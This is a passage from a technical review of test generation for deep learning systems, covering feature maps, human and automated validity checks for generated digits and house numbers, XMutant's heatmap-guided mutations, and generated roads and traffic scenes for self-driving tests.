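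| Accurate digit classifier | 263 | 0.028 |
| VGG16 | 346 | 0.052 |
| Weak digit classifier | 357 | 0.169 |

The automatic axes did about as well as those people had chosen. The accurate classifier's axes had the lowest impurity, just below that of rotation and boldness. The dissertation calls VGG16 comparable to rotation and boldness, although VGG16's impurity was 0.052 and theirs was 0.031, a difference several times the variation between runs.

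The weak classifier's result is poor evidence of how good its map's features are, because impurity also depends on how often the system fails. On the unaltered test images, the weak classifier's map had an impurity of 0.196. The accurate classifier misclassifies only 11 of the test set's 5s, far too few to produce that figure, so it must include the weak classifier's own errors. The weak classifier misclassifies about 12% of all test digits, and a map with a 12% failure rate in every cell would have an impurity of 0.21 however good its axes were.

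Cells with a single input also have an impurity of 0 by definition. Zohdinasab found that about 40% of cells in the photograph maps had only one input with either network. The comparison between networks is therefore reasonable, but these cells make both look better by lowering their impurity. On photographs, VGG16 gave an impurity of 0.011 for pizza and 0.047 for teddy, lower than the classifier under test gave for either. The generated pizza images filled 185 cells, while the existing training photographs filled 272, so the search covered only part of the known variety in three hours.

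The 2026 article adds a retraining experiment. The classifiers had failed on all the targeted inputs. Further training on DeepTheia's images raised their accuracy on such inputs to as much as 99.96%, with no significant loss of accuracy on other inputs.

### What an unnamed axis cannot tell a developer

Zohdinasab tested whether the automatic cells make sense to people by showing crowdworkers four images from one cell beside four from cells far apart on the map, and asking which group was more alike. The study collected 40 responses for digits and 40 for photographs. Workers chose the single-cell group 78.25% of the time for both. They chose the mixed group 4% of the time for digits and 8.75% for photographs, and otherwise saw no difference.

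This shows that distant cells look different, which is easier to achieve than making neighbouring cells look different. It does not show that people could say what the images in a cell have in common, or why the classifier fails on them. The dissertation lists the study under understandability, but the 2026 article more accurately calls the measured property cohesiveness and acknowledges that single features may be hard to interpret. The workers also did not judge whether a redrawn pizza was still a pizza.

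*SAFE Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2024) describes a related tool that uses a version of VGG to extract features from failing images, then groups similar images into clusters that each represent a plausible cause of failure. It has the same limitation, because a developer still has to look through a cluster and work out what the cause might be.

With named axes, a developer can ask for more thin, left-leaning digits, or tell colleagues to collect them. On DeepTheia's map, the developer would first have to run example images of such digits through the network to find their cell. If that network is the classifier under test, retraining it also changes the features, so a cell on the old map may have no counterpart on the new one. Using an external network such as VGG16 avoids this problem if the developer also keeps the two directions from the original analysis.

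## Human judgements of generated digits and house numbers

The crowdworkers who judged DeepJanus's digits in 2020 had to name a digit for every image, even an unreadable one. In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella let people reject an image. They also compared DeepJanus with four other generators and tried DeepJanus's curve model on photographs as well as handwriting.

### Five generators and 220 judges

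Of the other four generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models. Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of the model's first layers and keeps them within the range seen in training, while Sinvad sets no such limit.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a collection of small colour photographs of digits on house-number plates. All started from images of the digit 5. The study also covered ImageNet, with 20 pizza images per generator, but left out DeepJanus because Riccio and Tonella had no effective input model for everyday photographs.

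Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had two of them judge each image. For MNIST and SVHN, the workers chose one of the ten digits or answered that the image was not a handwritten digit or house number. An image counted as valid if both workers named a digit and as invalid if both rejected it. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed, which makes every generator look a little better because people tend to disagree about doubtful images. Weissl and colleagues later gave judges an "unsure" option and reported the share of such answers as a measure of ambiguity.

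The 2022 rule is also lenient because it counts two workers as agreeing that an image is valid even when they read different digits in it. Yet the study's own definition requires that people can label a valid input confidently.

Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus, so they were judging their own tool. Tonella also co-wrote *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced SelfOracle, one of the two automated validators in the study. However, Riccio and Tonella ran each generator with the settings its developers suggested and reported a very poor result for DeepJanus on house numbers.

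### Digits

The table shows the share of images that people accepted, counting only images on which both workers agreed, and how many of the accepted images they still read as a 5.

| Generator | What it alters | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
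| Sinvad | Generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Input model | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The two workers agreed on 96 of DeepJanus's 100 digits and accepted all 96. They read 89 of these as a 5, which gives the 93% in the table. The 100% validity rate comes from 96 images, so the true rate of invalid images could be as high as about 3%.

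Sinvad's digits were just as valid, but only 56 of them kept their label. A developer who collected 100 failures from each tool would therefore get 98 usable tests from DLFuzz, 89 from DeepJanus, 56 from Sinvad and 50 from Feature Perturbations, though DLFuzz's images are nearly copies of existing ones.

Later experiments with generative models have not clearly closed this gap. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), including Riccio, used nearly the same survey method in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Their best generator for digits started from 99 usable seeds and produced 42 failures that were valid and kept their label. The classifier was different, so the comparison with DeepJanus's 89 is rough. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* reports a larger improvement. Restricting the latent vector raised the share of digits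 that the two judges accepted from 44% to 80%, though the 44% is based on only 25 images.

### Why the 2020 figure was lower

In the 2020 survey, only 77% of the digits that the good classifier had misclassified counted as valid, compared with 91% for the poor classifier. These figures fall short of 100% partly because the survey counted an image as valid only if the worker read it as the seed's digit. The 2022 study measured this separately as label preservation, so its comparable figure is 93%, or 89% if the four disagreements count as failures.

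That is close to the poor classifier's 91% but well above the good classifier's 77%. Several differences between the studies could explain the remaining gap. The 2022 study tested an older network design, LeNet, and used only 5s, while the 2020 survey covered all ten digits. In 2020, Riccio and Tonella also sorted the misread digits by their distance from a printed digit and sampled evenly across that range, so the most deformed ones were included. Only one worker judged each image in that survey, so the hardest cases could not be excluded because workers disagreed.

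### The same curves on photographs

For SVHN, Riccio and Tonella reused the curve model they had built for MNIST, since both collections show digits. Workers agreed on 76 of the 100 images, accepting 46 and rejecting 30. The 61% judged valid was the lowest share of any generator. Workers read only four of the 46 as a 5, so DeepJanus produced four usable tests out of 100. DeepXplore, which did worse than DeepJanus on handwritten digits, produced 41.

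The main cause is the loss of information during tracing. Potrace works with only two tones, so any other shade or colour is lost before the first mutation. An MNIST image is already a light stroke on a black background, so it loses little more than its soft grey edges. A house number loses its colour, lighting and wall texture, leaving a black-and-white picture of contours.

Some of those contours may not belong to the digit. SVHN photographs sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, and neither the digit nor the background has a fixed colour. A shadow or the edge of a plate can also become a contour, and a mutation can then move it as if it were part of a stroke.

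The opposite can happen too, when a digit differs from its background mainly in colour. Suppose a red 5 with colour values (200, 40, 40) stands on a green door with values (40, 110, 40). A standard formula for brightness is

brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

which gives 88 for the digit and 81 for the door. With a cut-off halfway between 0 and 255, both become black and the 5 disappears, although anyone looking at the photograph would see it immediately. Setting the cut-off separately for each photograph could save this 5, but it could also turn faint shadows into solid shapes.

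A digit that disappeared completely during tracing would probably not appear in the results, because DeepJanus requires one image in each pair to be classified correctly. That image is also a black-and-white tracing, so the loss of colour alone cannot explain why the other is misclassified. But if tracing has already removed part of a digit, people have less to recognise once the search deforms it.

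The poor results on house numbers are partly due to the photographs, which are only 32 pixels square. Workers disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of the house numbers from every generator. Even DLFuzz, which makes faint changes, kept the label on only half of its valid house numbers. The generators that Maryam and colleagues tested also did badly, with at most 15 valid, label-preserving failures from 100 SVHN seeds.

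Riccio and Tonella surveyed only images that the classifier had misclassified, so they could not tell how many of the traced 5s people would have recognised before any mutation. One more small survey, using the traced seeds before mutation, would separate how much tracing made the digits harder to recognise from how much the search did.

### Faithfulness of the input model

The mutations and checks for SVHN came from the same digit model as the one used for MNIST, so the house numbers that people rejected could meet its constraints just as well as the handwritten digits that people accepted. The difference is that the model describes only outlines, which cover nearly everything that matters in an MNIST image but only a small part of a photograph.

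Riccio and Tonella therefore attribute invalid inputs from this kind of generator to the lack of a high-quality input model. They attribute invalid inputs from pixel-altering tools to corrupting too many pixels, and those from generative models to gaps in the latent space, where a small step can lead to a meaningless image. This means a validity rate measured in one domain does not carry over to another, even when the two are as similar as handwritten digits and house numbers. A better model of house numbers would need separate parameters for at least the digit's colour, the background and the lighting.

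### What the automated validators measure

Checking every generated image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested whether a program could do it. Both of their validators use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, trained on the same images as the classifier. It rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of images less accurately than familiar ones, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image does not resemble the training data.

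The first validator, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), comes from Dola and colleagues. Its autoencoder predicts a brightness μᵢ for each pixel value and a spread σᵢ, which is large where the network is uncertain. If xᵢ is the actual value, the logarithm of the image's probability under these predictions is, apart from a constant,

R = −Σ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + ln σᵢ]

and a higher R means a more familiar image. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the network rebuilds a pixel of an ordinary photograph with an error of 0.05 and a spread of 0.1. The first term is then 0.125. If it rebuilds a pure black pixel of a traced house number as dark grey, with an error of 0.3 and the same spread, the term is 4.5, or 36 times as large. Errors like this across a whole image soon push R below any reasonable threshold.

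Dola and colleagues set DAIV's threshold where it best separates images of the training subject from unrelated images. For house numbers, the unrelated images came from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. At that threshold, DAIV rejected 2.4% of real house numbers and accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. DAIV can therefore distinguish house numbers from unrelated photographs, which is easier than distinguishing readable house numbers from unreadable ones.

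SelfOracle needs no second collection. Its developers designed it to warn when a self-driving car is in unfamiliar conditions, such as rain or snow. It fits a statistical curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may reject by mistake. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, a very lenient setting.

Even so, SelfOracle accepted only one of DeepJanus's 100 house numbers, and DAIV accepted none. Both workers had judged that one image invalid, so the validators rejected all 46 images that people had agreed were readable.

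The workers' judgements differed from the validators' results because workers looked for a digit and could ignore missing colour, whereas the validators measured how closely the pixels resembled SVHN photographs. None of those photographs looks like a black-and-white tracing. On MNIST, where tracings do resemble the training images, DAIV accepted 97% of DeepJanus's digits and SelfOracle accepted all of them.

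The validators also accepted images that people did not read as the intended digit. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers. Workers agreed on 74 of these images and judged 67 of them valid, but they read only six as the intended 5. An image's resemblance to the training data does not show whether its label is still correct, because a convincing 1 resembles that data as much as a convincing 5 does. For this reason, Maryam and colleagues did not use automated validators in their own study.

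The two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, agreed with people 78% of the time on average across all the image sets, but this average poorly predicts the rate for any particular generator. On DeepJanus's house numbers, DAIV agreed with people 39% of the time and SelfOracle 38%, and nearly all of that agreement came from rejecting everything. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, so their 87% accuracy is the average share of images that people accepted. The pizza images they wrongly accepted included several from Sinvad that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts.

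The validators' rejection of the house numbers was still partly justified, because a classifier trained to read house numbers from colour photographs will rarely receive a black-and-white outline in use. People can read the digit in such an outline, so a failure on it may be valid, but it may reveal little about how the classifier handles real photographs. The validators detected this lack of realism, which the workers had not been asked to judge.

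A validator could also learn from people which differences matter. Ghobari and colleagues' system compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It trains a small classifier on images that people have already judged, and refers an image to a person when the classifier's confidence is too low. With the same amount of manual work, it reached an average accuracy of 97%, and using several measures accounted for a 15% gain over reconstruction error alone. If people accepted images without colour, such a system could learn to accept them too. However, Ghobari and colleagues tested it on altered photographs, including power-grid images with added weather, and not on traced digits. It also needs a lot of human judgement, since people had already labelled between a quarter and three quarters of the images in these comparisons.

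## XMutant and mutations guided by explanations of the network

A search that needs fewer mutations to reach a failure should produce fewer invalid tests for a validator to remove. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion move control points at random, so many of their mutations barely affect the network's answer. Chen and colleagues built XMutant, which uses a heatmap to score each pixel's influence on that answer and then changes the input model near the most influential pixels.

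For digits, XMutant tests three kinds of heatmap computed from the network's gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients over a series of scaled versions of the image. Grad-CAM++ uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers detect local patterns in the image). All three need access to the network's internals, whereas DeepJanus needs only its outputs.

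### From a heatmap to a moved control point

XMutant starts from a digit that the network classifies correctly. It traces the digit into Bézier curves, as DeepJanus does, and computes a heatmap for the redrawn image. It rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and drops values below 0.1 as noise. The tracing gives a list of control points, 13 for the handwritten 3 in Chen and colleagues' example.

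Next, XMutant assigns every pixel to the nearest control point, which divides the image into one cluster per point. The weight of control point cₖ is

wₖ = Σ H(p) / max(1, ‖p − cₖ‖)

where the sum runs over the pixels p in its cluster, H(p) is the heatmap's value at p, and ‖p − cₖ‖ is the distance from p to the control point. Bright pixels close to the point add the most. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a pixel lies exactly on the point.

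XMutant then draws a control point at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and moves it towards the cluster's centre of intensity,

aₖ = Σ H(p) p / Σ H(p)

which is the average position of the cluster's pixels, weighted by their brightness in the heatmap.

Suppose a control point lies at (10, 10) and its cluster has three pixels above the cut-off: (11, 10) with a value of 0.5, (13, 10) with 0.9 and (13, 14) with 0.6. Their distances from the point are 1, 3 and 5, so the weight is

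0.5/1 + 0.9/3 + 0.6/5 = 0.92

If the weights of all 13 points add up to 4.6, XMutant picks this one with 20% probability, compared with about 8% without the heatmap. Moving the control point 0.6 pixels towards the centre of intensity at (12.5, 11.2) takes it to about (10.54, 10.26).

Chen and colleagues sampled the size of each move between 0 and 1.2, twice the upper limit of 0.6 that Riccio and Tonella had used for DeepJanus. XMutant renders the new curves and runs the classifier. If the classifier misclassifies the digit, XMutant stores it as a failure and stops working on that seed. Otherwise, it computes a new heatmap for the mutated digit and moves another point.

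Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler way to weight each point, by averaging the heatmap over a 3-by-3-pixel square around it. This average doesn't indicate which way to move the point, so XMutant moves it in a random direction. Using squares of other sizes changed the failure rate by no more than about two percentage points.

### Choosing the point and choosing the direction

The digit experiment began with 2,000 MNIST images as seeds, 200 of each digit. Chen and colleagues removed 23 that the classifier already misclassified and mutated each of the rest up to 1,000 times. The table shows the share of seeds that had led to a failure by each stage, with heatmaps generated by SmoothGrad.

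| Mutations per seed | Random point and direction | Point chosen by heatmap, random direction | Point and direction chosen by heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 11% | 44% |
| 200 | 15% | 24% | 77% |
| 500 | 43% | 55% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 78% | 99% |

Most of the improvement comes from the direction of the mutation. Choosing the point by its weight raises the failure rate after 200 mutations from 15% to 24%, and moving it towards the centre of intensity raises the rate to 77%. The other heatmaps showed a similar pattern, although Integrated Gradients reached only 92% after 1,000 mutations.

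It is less clear whether the direction is effective because of the information in the heatmap. A SmoothGrad heatmap marks where the classifier is sensitive to change, but not which change would lower its confidence. Moving a point towards a centre of intensity can also take it further, because successive moves can push it the same way, while random moves largely cancel out. With 13 control points, 200 mutations move each point about 15 times. Fifteen moves of average size in one direction add up to 9 pixels. In random directions, with a root mean square step size of 0.69 pixels, the typical net displacement is only √15 × 0.69, or about 2.7 pixels.

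A fair test of the heatmap's direction would therefore be to move each point repeatedly towards an arbitrary fixed target. If that worked nearly as well, consistent movement would explain most of the gain. Chen and colleagues argue that XMutant does not need accurate explanations, since it found more failures with every kind of heatmap they tried. That result fits their view that even a rough hint is useful, but consistent movement could also explain much of the gain.

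### A baseline without DeepJanus's search

Chen and colleagues call the random method in the table DeepJanus, but it only applies DeepJanus's mutation operator repeatedly to one input. It lacks the full generator's input pairs, fitness functions, archive and repopulation, so even a mutation that makes the classifier more confident is kept, and the next one builds on it.

XMutant does not use a fitness function either. Chen and colleagues explain in the published version that they left it out deliberately, to isolate the effect of guided mutation. The experiment is therefore a sound comparison of two ways to mutate a digit, but it does not establish that XMutant finds more failures than DeepJanus, even though they describe their baseline as a state-of-the-art generator. Selection would probably help the random method more, since it wastes more of its steps. Chen and colleagues suggest adding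 guided mutation to existing search tools, and the combination could be compared directly with the full DeepJanus.

The study's headline figures also depend on how many mutations are counted. The claim of 125% more failing digits applies after 500 mutations, when 97% of digits had failed with Grad-CAM++ and 43% with the baseline. After 1,000 mutations the advantage is about 41%. The claim that XMutant is up to seven times faster compares the areas under the two failure curves over the first 100 mutations, so it measures speed in mutations rather than seconds. Computing a SmoothGrad heatmap adds 87% to the time per mutation, which reduces the factor from 7 to about 3.7. With Grad-CAM++ and random directions, the extra computation outweighs the benefit, and the factor falls to 0.58.

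Chen and colleagues also compared XMutant with tools that alter pixels. XMutant with Grad-CAM++ caused failures from 74% of the seeds, compared with 60% for DLFuzz and 44% for the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. DeepXplore produced only 44 failures from 2,000 seeds because it added noise to just the upper-left part of the image.

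To see how well the failures represented real handwriting, they used VGG16 to extract features from the images. A generated digit lay near 41% of the real digits for XMutant and 34% for DLFuzz. The measure favours new but natural shapes, which suits XMutant's purpose. It does not check whether images keep their intended labels, and in the earlier human study people still read the intended digit in 99% of DLFuzz's valid images.

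### Validity after many mutations

Chen and colleagues used SelfOracle, the validator based on reconstruction errors, to check the misread digits that XMutant and the baseline produced. The share of the baseline's failures that SelfOracle accepted as valid fell steeply as mutations accumulated, particularly after about 200 mutations. For XMutant, the share settled at 95%.

They interpret 95% as the rate at which SelfOracle accepts ordinary digits, so XMutant's failures would look as typical as real handwriting. But they also give SelfOracle's false-alarm rate as 0.05%, which would mean it accepts 99.95% of ordinary digits. The interpretation works only if the false-alarm rate was actually 5%, written as the fraction 0.05.

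Ten people also labelled the images as a digit from 0 to 9 or as unrecognisable. They considered about 90% of XMutant's failures valid and read the intended digit in about 70%. The baseline scored lower on both measures and kept declining. About a fifth of XMutant's failures were therefore readable as a different digit, so the classifier may have been right about those.

These percentages give a rough estimate of how many seeds led to a usable failure. XMutant made 99% of seeds fail and kept the label in about 70% of those failures, so about 69% of its seeds led to a usable failure. The baseline made 70% of seeds fail and kept the label less often than XMutant did, so its share is below 49%. Guided mutation still produces more usable failures, but its lead is smaller than the failure rates suggest at 100 mutations and somewhat larger at 1,000.

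XMutant's 70% is well below the 89% that the full DeepJanus reached in the 2022 study by Riccio and Tonella, where 89 of 100 failing digits kept their label. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2022 study used only 5s and a different classifier, and DeepJanus took smaller steps. Still, they give reason to doubt that mutations guided by a heatmap preserve labels better than a full search.

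The baseline declines because small moves add up and it never compares the digit with its seed. If one step can shift a point by at most s, n steps can shift it by up to n × s. Even steps in random directions typically move it about √n times the size of one step.

On a digit with 13 control points, 200 random mutations typically displace each point by 2.7 pixels, about the width of an MNIST stroke. After 1,000 mutations, each point has moved about 77 times and typically lies 6 pixels from its starting position, more than a fifth of the image's width. The outline usually shifts less than the points do, but because many points drift at once, a digit can become unreadable even if no single mutation appears to be the cause.

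This also explains much of the difference between XMutant and the baseline. With SmoothGrad, 88% of XMutant's seeds had failed within 300 mutations, compared with 26% of the baseline's. The baseline's later failures come from digits that have gone through hundreds of moves, which XMutant has few of. XMutant's validity rate stays steady because its runs stop early, so it does not show that a digit would stay valid through 1,000 guided moves. Guided moves cancel each other out less, so they might well make a digit invalid sooner if the classifier kept classifying it correctly.

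Unlike DeepHyperion-CS, XMutant's algorithm does not limit the distance from the original seed. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes such limits as a common way to discard images that have changed too much, but avoids strict limits in its own pixel-based generator because fog or a change in lighting alters most of an image without making it unreadable. This objection is weak for digits drawn from curves, since the renderer cannot produce fog.

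### Roads and changing heatmaps

For a whole drive, a single heatmap says little about which part of the road to change. XMutant computes one for every camera frame and measures how much it differs from the previous one:

ΔHₜ = (1/N) Σ |Hₜ(p) − Hₜ₋₁(p)|

where N is the number of pixels. It divides the road into sections, each starting at a control point, and averages ΔHₜ over the frames from each section. That average is the control point's weight. If the heatmaps change by 0.09 per frame in one bend and by 0.03 on a straight section, XMutant is three times as likely to pick the control point of the bend. Earlier work by Andrea Stocco and colleagues had linked rapidly changing heatmaps to poor driving.

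The chosen point can move left or right, at right angles to the centre line. XMutant compares the average brightness of the left and right halves of the heatmaps and moves the point towards the brighter side. Chen and colleagues also tried moving it towards the darker side and choosing a side at random. Each move was 4 units, half the width of the road.

The experiment used the Udacity driving simulator and a DAVE-2 network trained on a human driver's steering. The car drove on 60 random roads, each with 12 control points. It completed 55 of them without trouble, and these became the seeds. The table compares the baseline with Grad-CAM++ and a random choice of side.

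| Mutations per road | Random point | Point chosen by heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% |
| 20 | 75% | 95% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% |
| 40 | 95% | 95% |

The preprint stops at 30 mutations, by which point guided mutation had found failures on 52 roads (95%) and the baseline on 46 (84%). The published version extends the runs to 40 mutations, by which point the baseline has caught up. Guidance therefore found failures sooner but did not find them on more roads in the end. Needing fewer mutations still matters when each one requires a simulated drive, and the heatmaps added only 16% to the time. The benefit also depends on how the heatmap is computed, since all three versions with Grad-CAM++ needed significantly fewer mutations than the baseline, but none of those with Integrated Gradients did.

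On digits, the direction mattered far more than the choice of point. Choosing the point helped a great deal on roads, but choosing the side by brightness brought no consistent gain. One likely reason the point matters is that a car may handle most of a road easily and struggle in one section, so mutating the road elsewhere has little effect. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak effect of direction partly to the simulator, which can produce different drives on the same road.

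The XMutant paper also compares driving before and after 6,622 individual mutations, using the car's largest distance from the centre and its steering in the altered section. Random mutations made driving worse about as often as they made it better, whereas XMutant's tended to make it worse. This supports the claim that changes in the heatmaps help to locate difficult sections.

Nobody judged whether the resulting roads were valid. Chen and colleagues used the same three checks as DeepJanus, which do not limit how sharp mutation can make a bend. The 95% is therefore the share of roads that XMutant made too difficult for the car, and an unknown number of them may have bends too sharp for a real road.

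### Words as an input model

XMutant represents a film review as a sequence of words and changes it one part at a time, using two mutations that DeepAtash also used. It can replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, or insert "and" plus a synonym after an adjective or adverb. The network under test labels reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy.

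Gradient methods cannot work on words directly, because there is nothing halfway between two words. The network's first layer converts each word into a list of numbers, so XMutant removes that layer, computes the gradients for these lists, and combines the results for each word into one score. With SmoothGrad, the score measures only how sensitive the answer is to the word, while with Integrated Gradients it also has a sign, which is positive for words that support the current answer and negative for words that count against it.

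XMutant can use the sign to decide which words to reinforce. In one review, "promptly" counted against the network's answer, so XMutant could change it to "promptly and quickly". It left "overwhelmed" alone because that word supported the answer. The sign can't guide synonym replacement in the same way, because nobody knows in advance whether the new word will have a stronger or weaker effect.

After 100 mutations, 76% of the 174 reviews had led to a failure with Integrated Gradients, about 55% with SmoothGrad (without the sign), and 32% with random mutation. A third method, LIME, also reached 76%, but each mutation took more than 200 times as long as a random one because LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the review.

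The word model replaces words only with listed synonyms, but whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Shiny" can replace "bright" in a description of a coin but not of a child. Meaning can also drift over repeated replacements, much as a control point's position can. Each step from "bright" to "glossy" to "slick" links related words, but changing "a bright film" to "a slick film" may turn praise into a complaint.

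Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to classify the altered reviews as "positive", "negative" or "invalid", rather than having people read them all. They repeated the question five times. Based on its answers, more than 89% of the failures were valid and more than 75% kept their label, for both XMutant and the baseline.

Five people checked 18 of the model's judgements, and their agreement was substantial. However, they saw the model's answer and explanation before deciding whether these fitted the review, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the text themselves. Eighteen cases are also too few to estimate an error rate for the whole set.

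A later study of text classifiers, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026), gives more reason for caution. Chen and Besenk filtered altered texts with automatic checks for unchanged meaning and fluency. Deleting the most influential word from short film reviews changed one classifier's answer in 17.6% of cases, but only 1.7% of the altered texts both changed the answer and passed the checks.

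Even those checks passed too many crude edits. In a sample that people also judged, the checks passed 37.5% of the texts with a deleted word, while people found only 19.3% both fluent and true to the original label. For texts with words inserted at random, the figures were 31.4% and 8.6%. XMutant's reviews were judged by GPT-4o mini instead, so the size of the error may differ, but "promptly and quickly" is also a mechanical edit.

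Chen and Besenk obtained better texts by having a language model rewrite the sentence around the chosen word, and people accepted 74.1% of these texts. With this method, choosing the word by its influence instead of at random raised the share of texts that both caused a failure and passed the checks from 3.9% to 4.6%. Rewriting instead of deleting raised that share more, from 1.5% to 4.3%.

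## Generated roads, traffic scenes and robot terrain

People can judge whether a digit or a film review is valid by looking at it. A simulated drive is harder to judge because it can be invalid in more ways. The road may be impossible to build, or another car may drive so recklessly that nobody could avoid a crash. Researchers were working on such problems before DeepJanus.

### Road networks and braking scenes

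AsFault borrows its method from video games, whose developers often generate scenery by algorithm because building it by hand is slow. Müller's master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), describes how to evolve flat two-lane roads of fixed width, connect them into a network, and give a car a path to follow through it. The search changes a network by replacing a road segment or by combining parts of two networks. Müller wanted the tests to be "valid and solvable", so the roads must be well formed and the car must also be able to finish the route.

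Alessio Gambi, Müller and Gordon Fraser presented AsFault in *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (2019). It caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing. A car may fail at a bend only because of the stretch of road before it, and combining two road networks can separate the two. *Preliminary Evaluation of Path-aware Crossover Operators for Search-Based Test Data Generation* (2021) proposes ways of combining roads that better keep them together, with promising early results.

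Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians by varying the whole scene around the car. Four parameters set the rain or snow, fog, visibility and road shape. Five more set the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates.

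Some combinations make no sense, so the input model includes constraints. For example, a scene without fog must have maximum visibility, and the pedestrian's permitted starting area depends on whether the road is straight, curved or ramped. The search operators keep scenes within these constraints. A mutation that changes the fog also picks a compatible visibility, and any number that mutation pushes out of range is moved to the nearest limit. Mutation never changes the road shape, because that could put the pedestrian outside the permitted area, so the variety of road shapes must come from the starting population.

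Each simulation took about 1.2 minutes, so Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used decision trees to direct the search. A decision tree sorts scenes by simple conditions, such as whether the pedestrian moves at 7.2 km/h or faster. After a few rounds of search, the algorithm builds a tree from all the scenes simulated so far, then searches only the branches where more than half the scenes are critical. A scene is critical if the system detects a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hits the pedestrian at over 30 km/h.

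In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenes were critical, but the share was 69% among scenes with a faster pedestrian, a curve with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, and a certain range of walking directions. Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, the guided search found 731 distinct critical scenes, while the same search without trees found 411. Three engineers at the company involved found the resulting descriptions understandable. They suggested, for instance, that a camera with a wider field of view might detect pedestrians on bends sooner.

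But a scene can count as critical even if the car could not have stopped. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits may make some of these collisions unavoidable, and suggest warning drivers to slow down in such places. The 731 scenes are therefore useful for finding dangerous conditions, but some may not reveal a fault in the braking system.

### How the competitions rejected invalid roads

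From 2021, an annual workshop on search-based testing held a competition for tools that generate roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) describe the second competition in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*. It compared the tools on efficiency, effectiveness and the variety of failures they found. Their entry, WOGAN, generates roads with a generative adversarial network.

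*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's third edition, which Riccio helped to organise. Each tool submitted a road as a list of points, and the organisers' software joined them with cubic splines, much as DeepJanus does. Before simulating a road, the software checked that it did not cross itself, stayed inside a map 200 metres square, and had no overly sharp turns. DeepJanus does not check for sharp turns.

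Six tools had three hours per run to test two drivers. One was BeamNG.AI, the simulator's own driver, which receives the shape of the road in advance and drove at up to 70 km/h. The other was a DAVE-2 network, limited to 25 km/h. The table gives averages per run. The numbers of valid and invalid roads are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Tool | BeamNG.AI: valid | Invalid | Failures | DAVE-2: valid | Invalid | Failures |
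|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 266 | 12 | 43.3 | 129 | 5 | 6.0 |
| EvoMBT | 295 | 0 | 13.5 | 161 | 0 | 1.4 |
| RIGAA | 305 | 17 | 30.3 | 178 | 6 | 4.2 |
| RoadSign | 220 | 5 | 1.8 | 102 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Spirale | 341 | 88 | 0.8 | 187 | 45 | 0.2 |
| WOGAN | 399 | 337 | 22.8 | 278 | 252 | 0.4 |

WOGAN produced the most valid roads for both drivers, so its many invalid roads cannot have taken up much of its time, although Biagiola and colleagues write that they reduced its effectiveness. A geometric check before the simulation is so quick that a tool can fail it often without losing much time. WOGAN's weakness was that its valid roads were easier. About 6% of them made BeamNG.AI fail, compared with 16% of CRAG's. EvoMBT produced no invalid roads but finished fourth, just behind WOGAN.

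The final ranking depended on the variety of failures, which the organisers measured with a feature map like DeepHyperion's. Its four axes were the range of directions the road covers, its sharpest curvature, the variation in steering and the car's average lane position. The organisers calculated these features only for the 30 metres before and after the point where the car left its lane, so sharp bends elsewhere on the road did not affect the result. CRAG came first and RIGAA second.

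The format later changed. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) describes an edition that used roads from three generators that a simulator had already run.

### Points or curvatures

How a road is described in numbers affects how often a random road is valid. The simplest description is a list of points anywhere on the map. If four points are placed at random in a square, the segment joining the first two crosses the segment joining the other two with probability 25/108, or about 23%. A road through ten random points has nine straight segments and 28 pairs of segments that do not share an end, so it crosses itself about 6.5 times on average. Almost no such road is valid. DeepJanus reduces this problem by placing each point of a seed road 25 metres from the previous one.

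The alternative is a list of curvatures, which state how sharply the road turns at each step. In its simplest form, a road with steps of length s, headings θᵢ and curvatures κᵢ follows the rule

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢs

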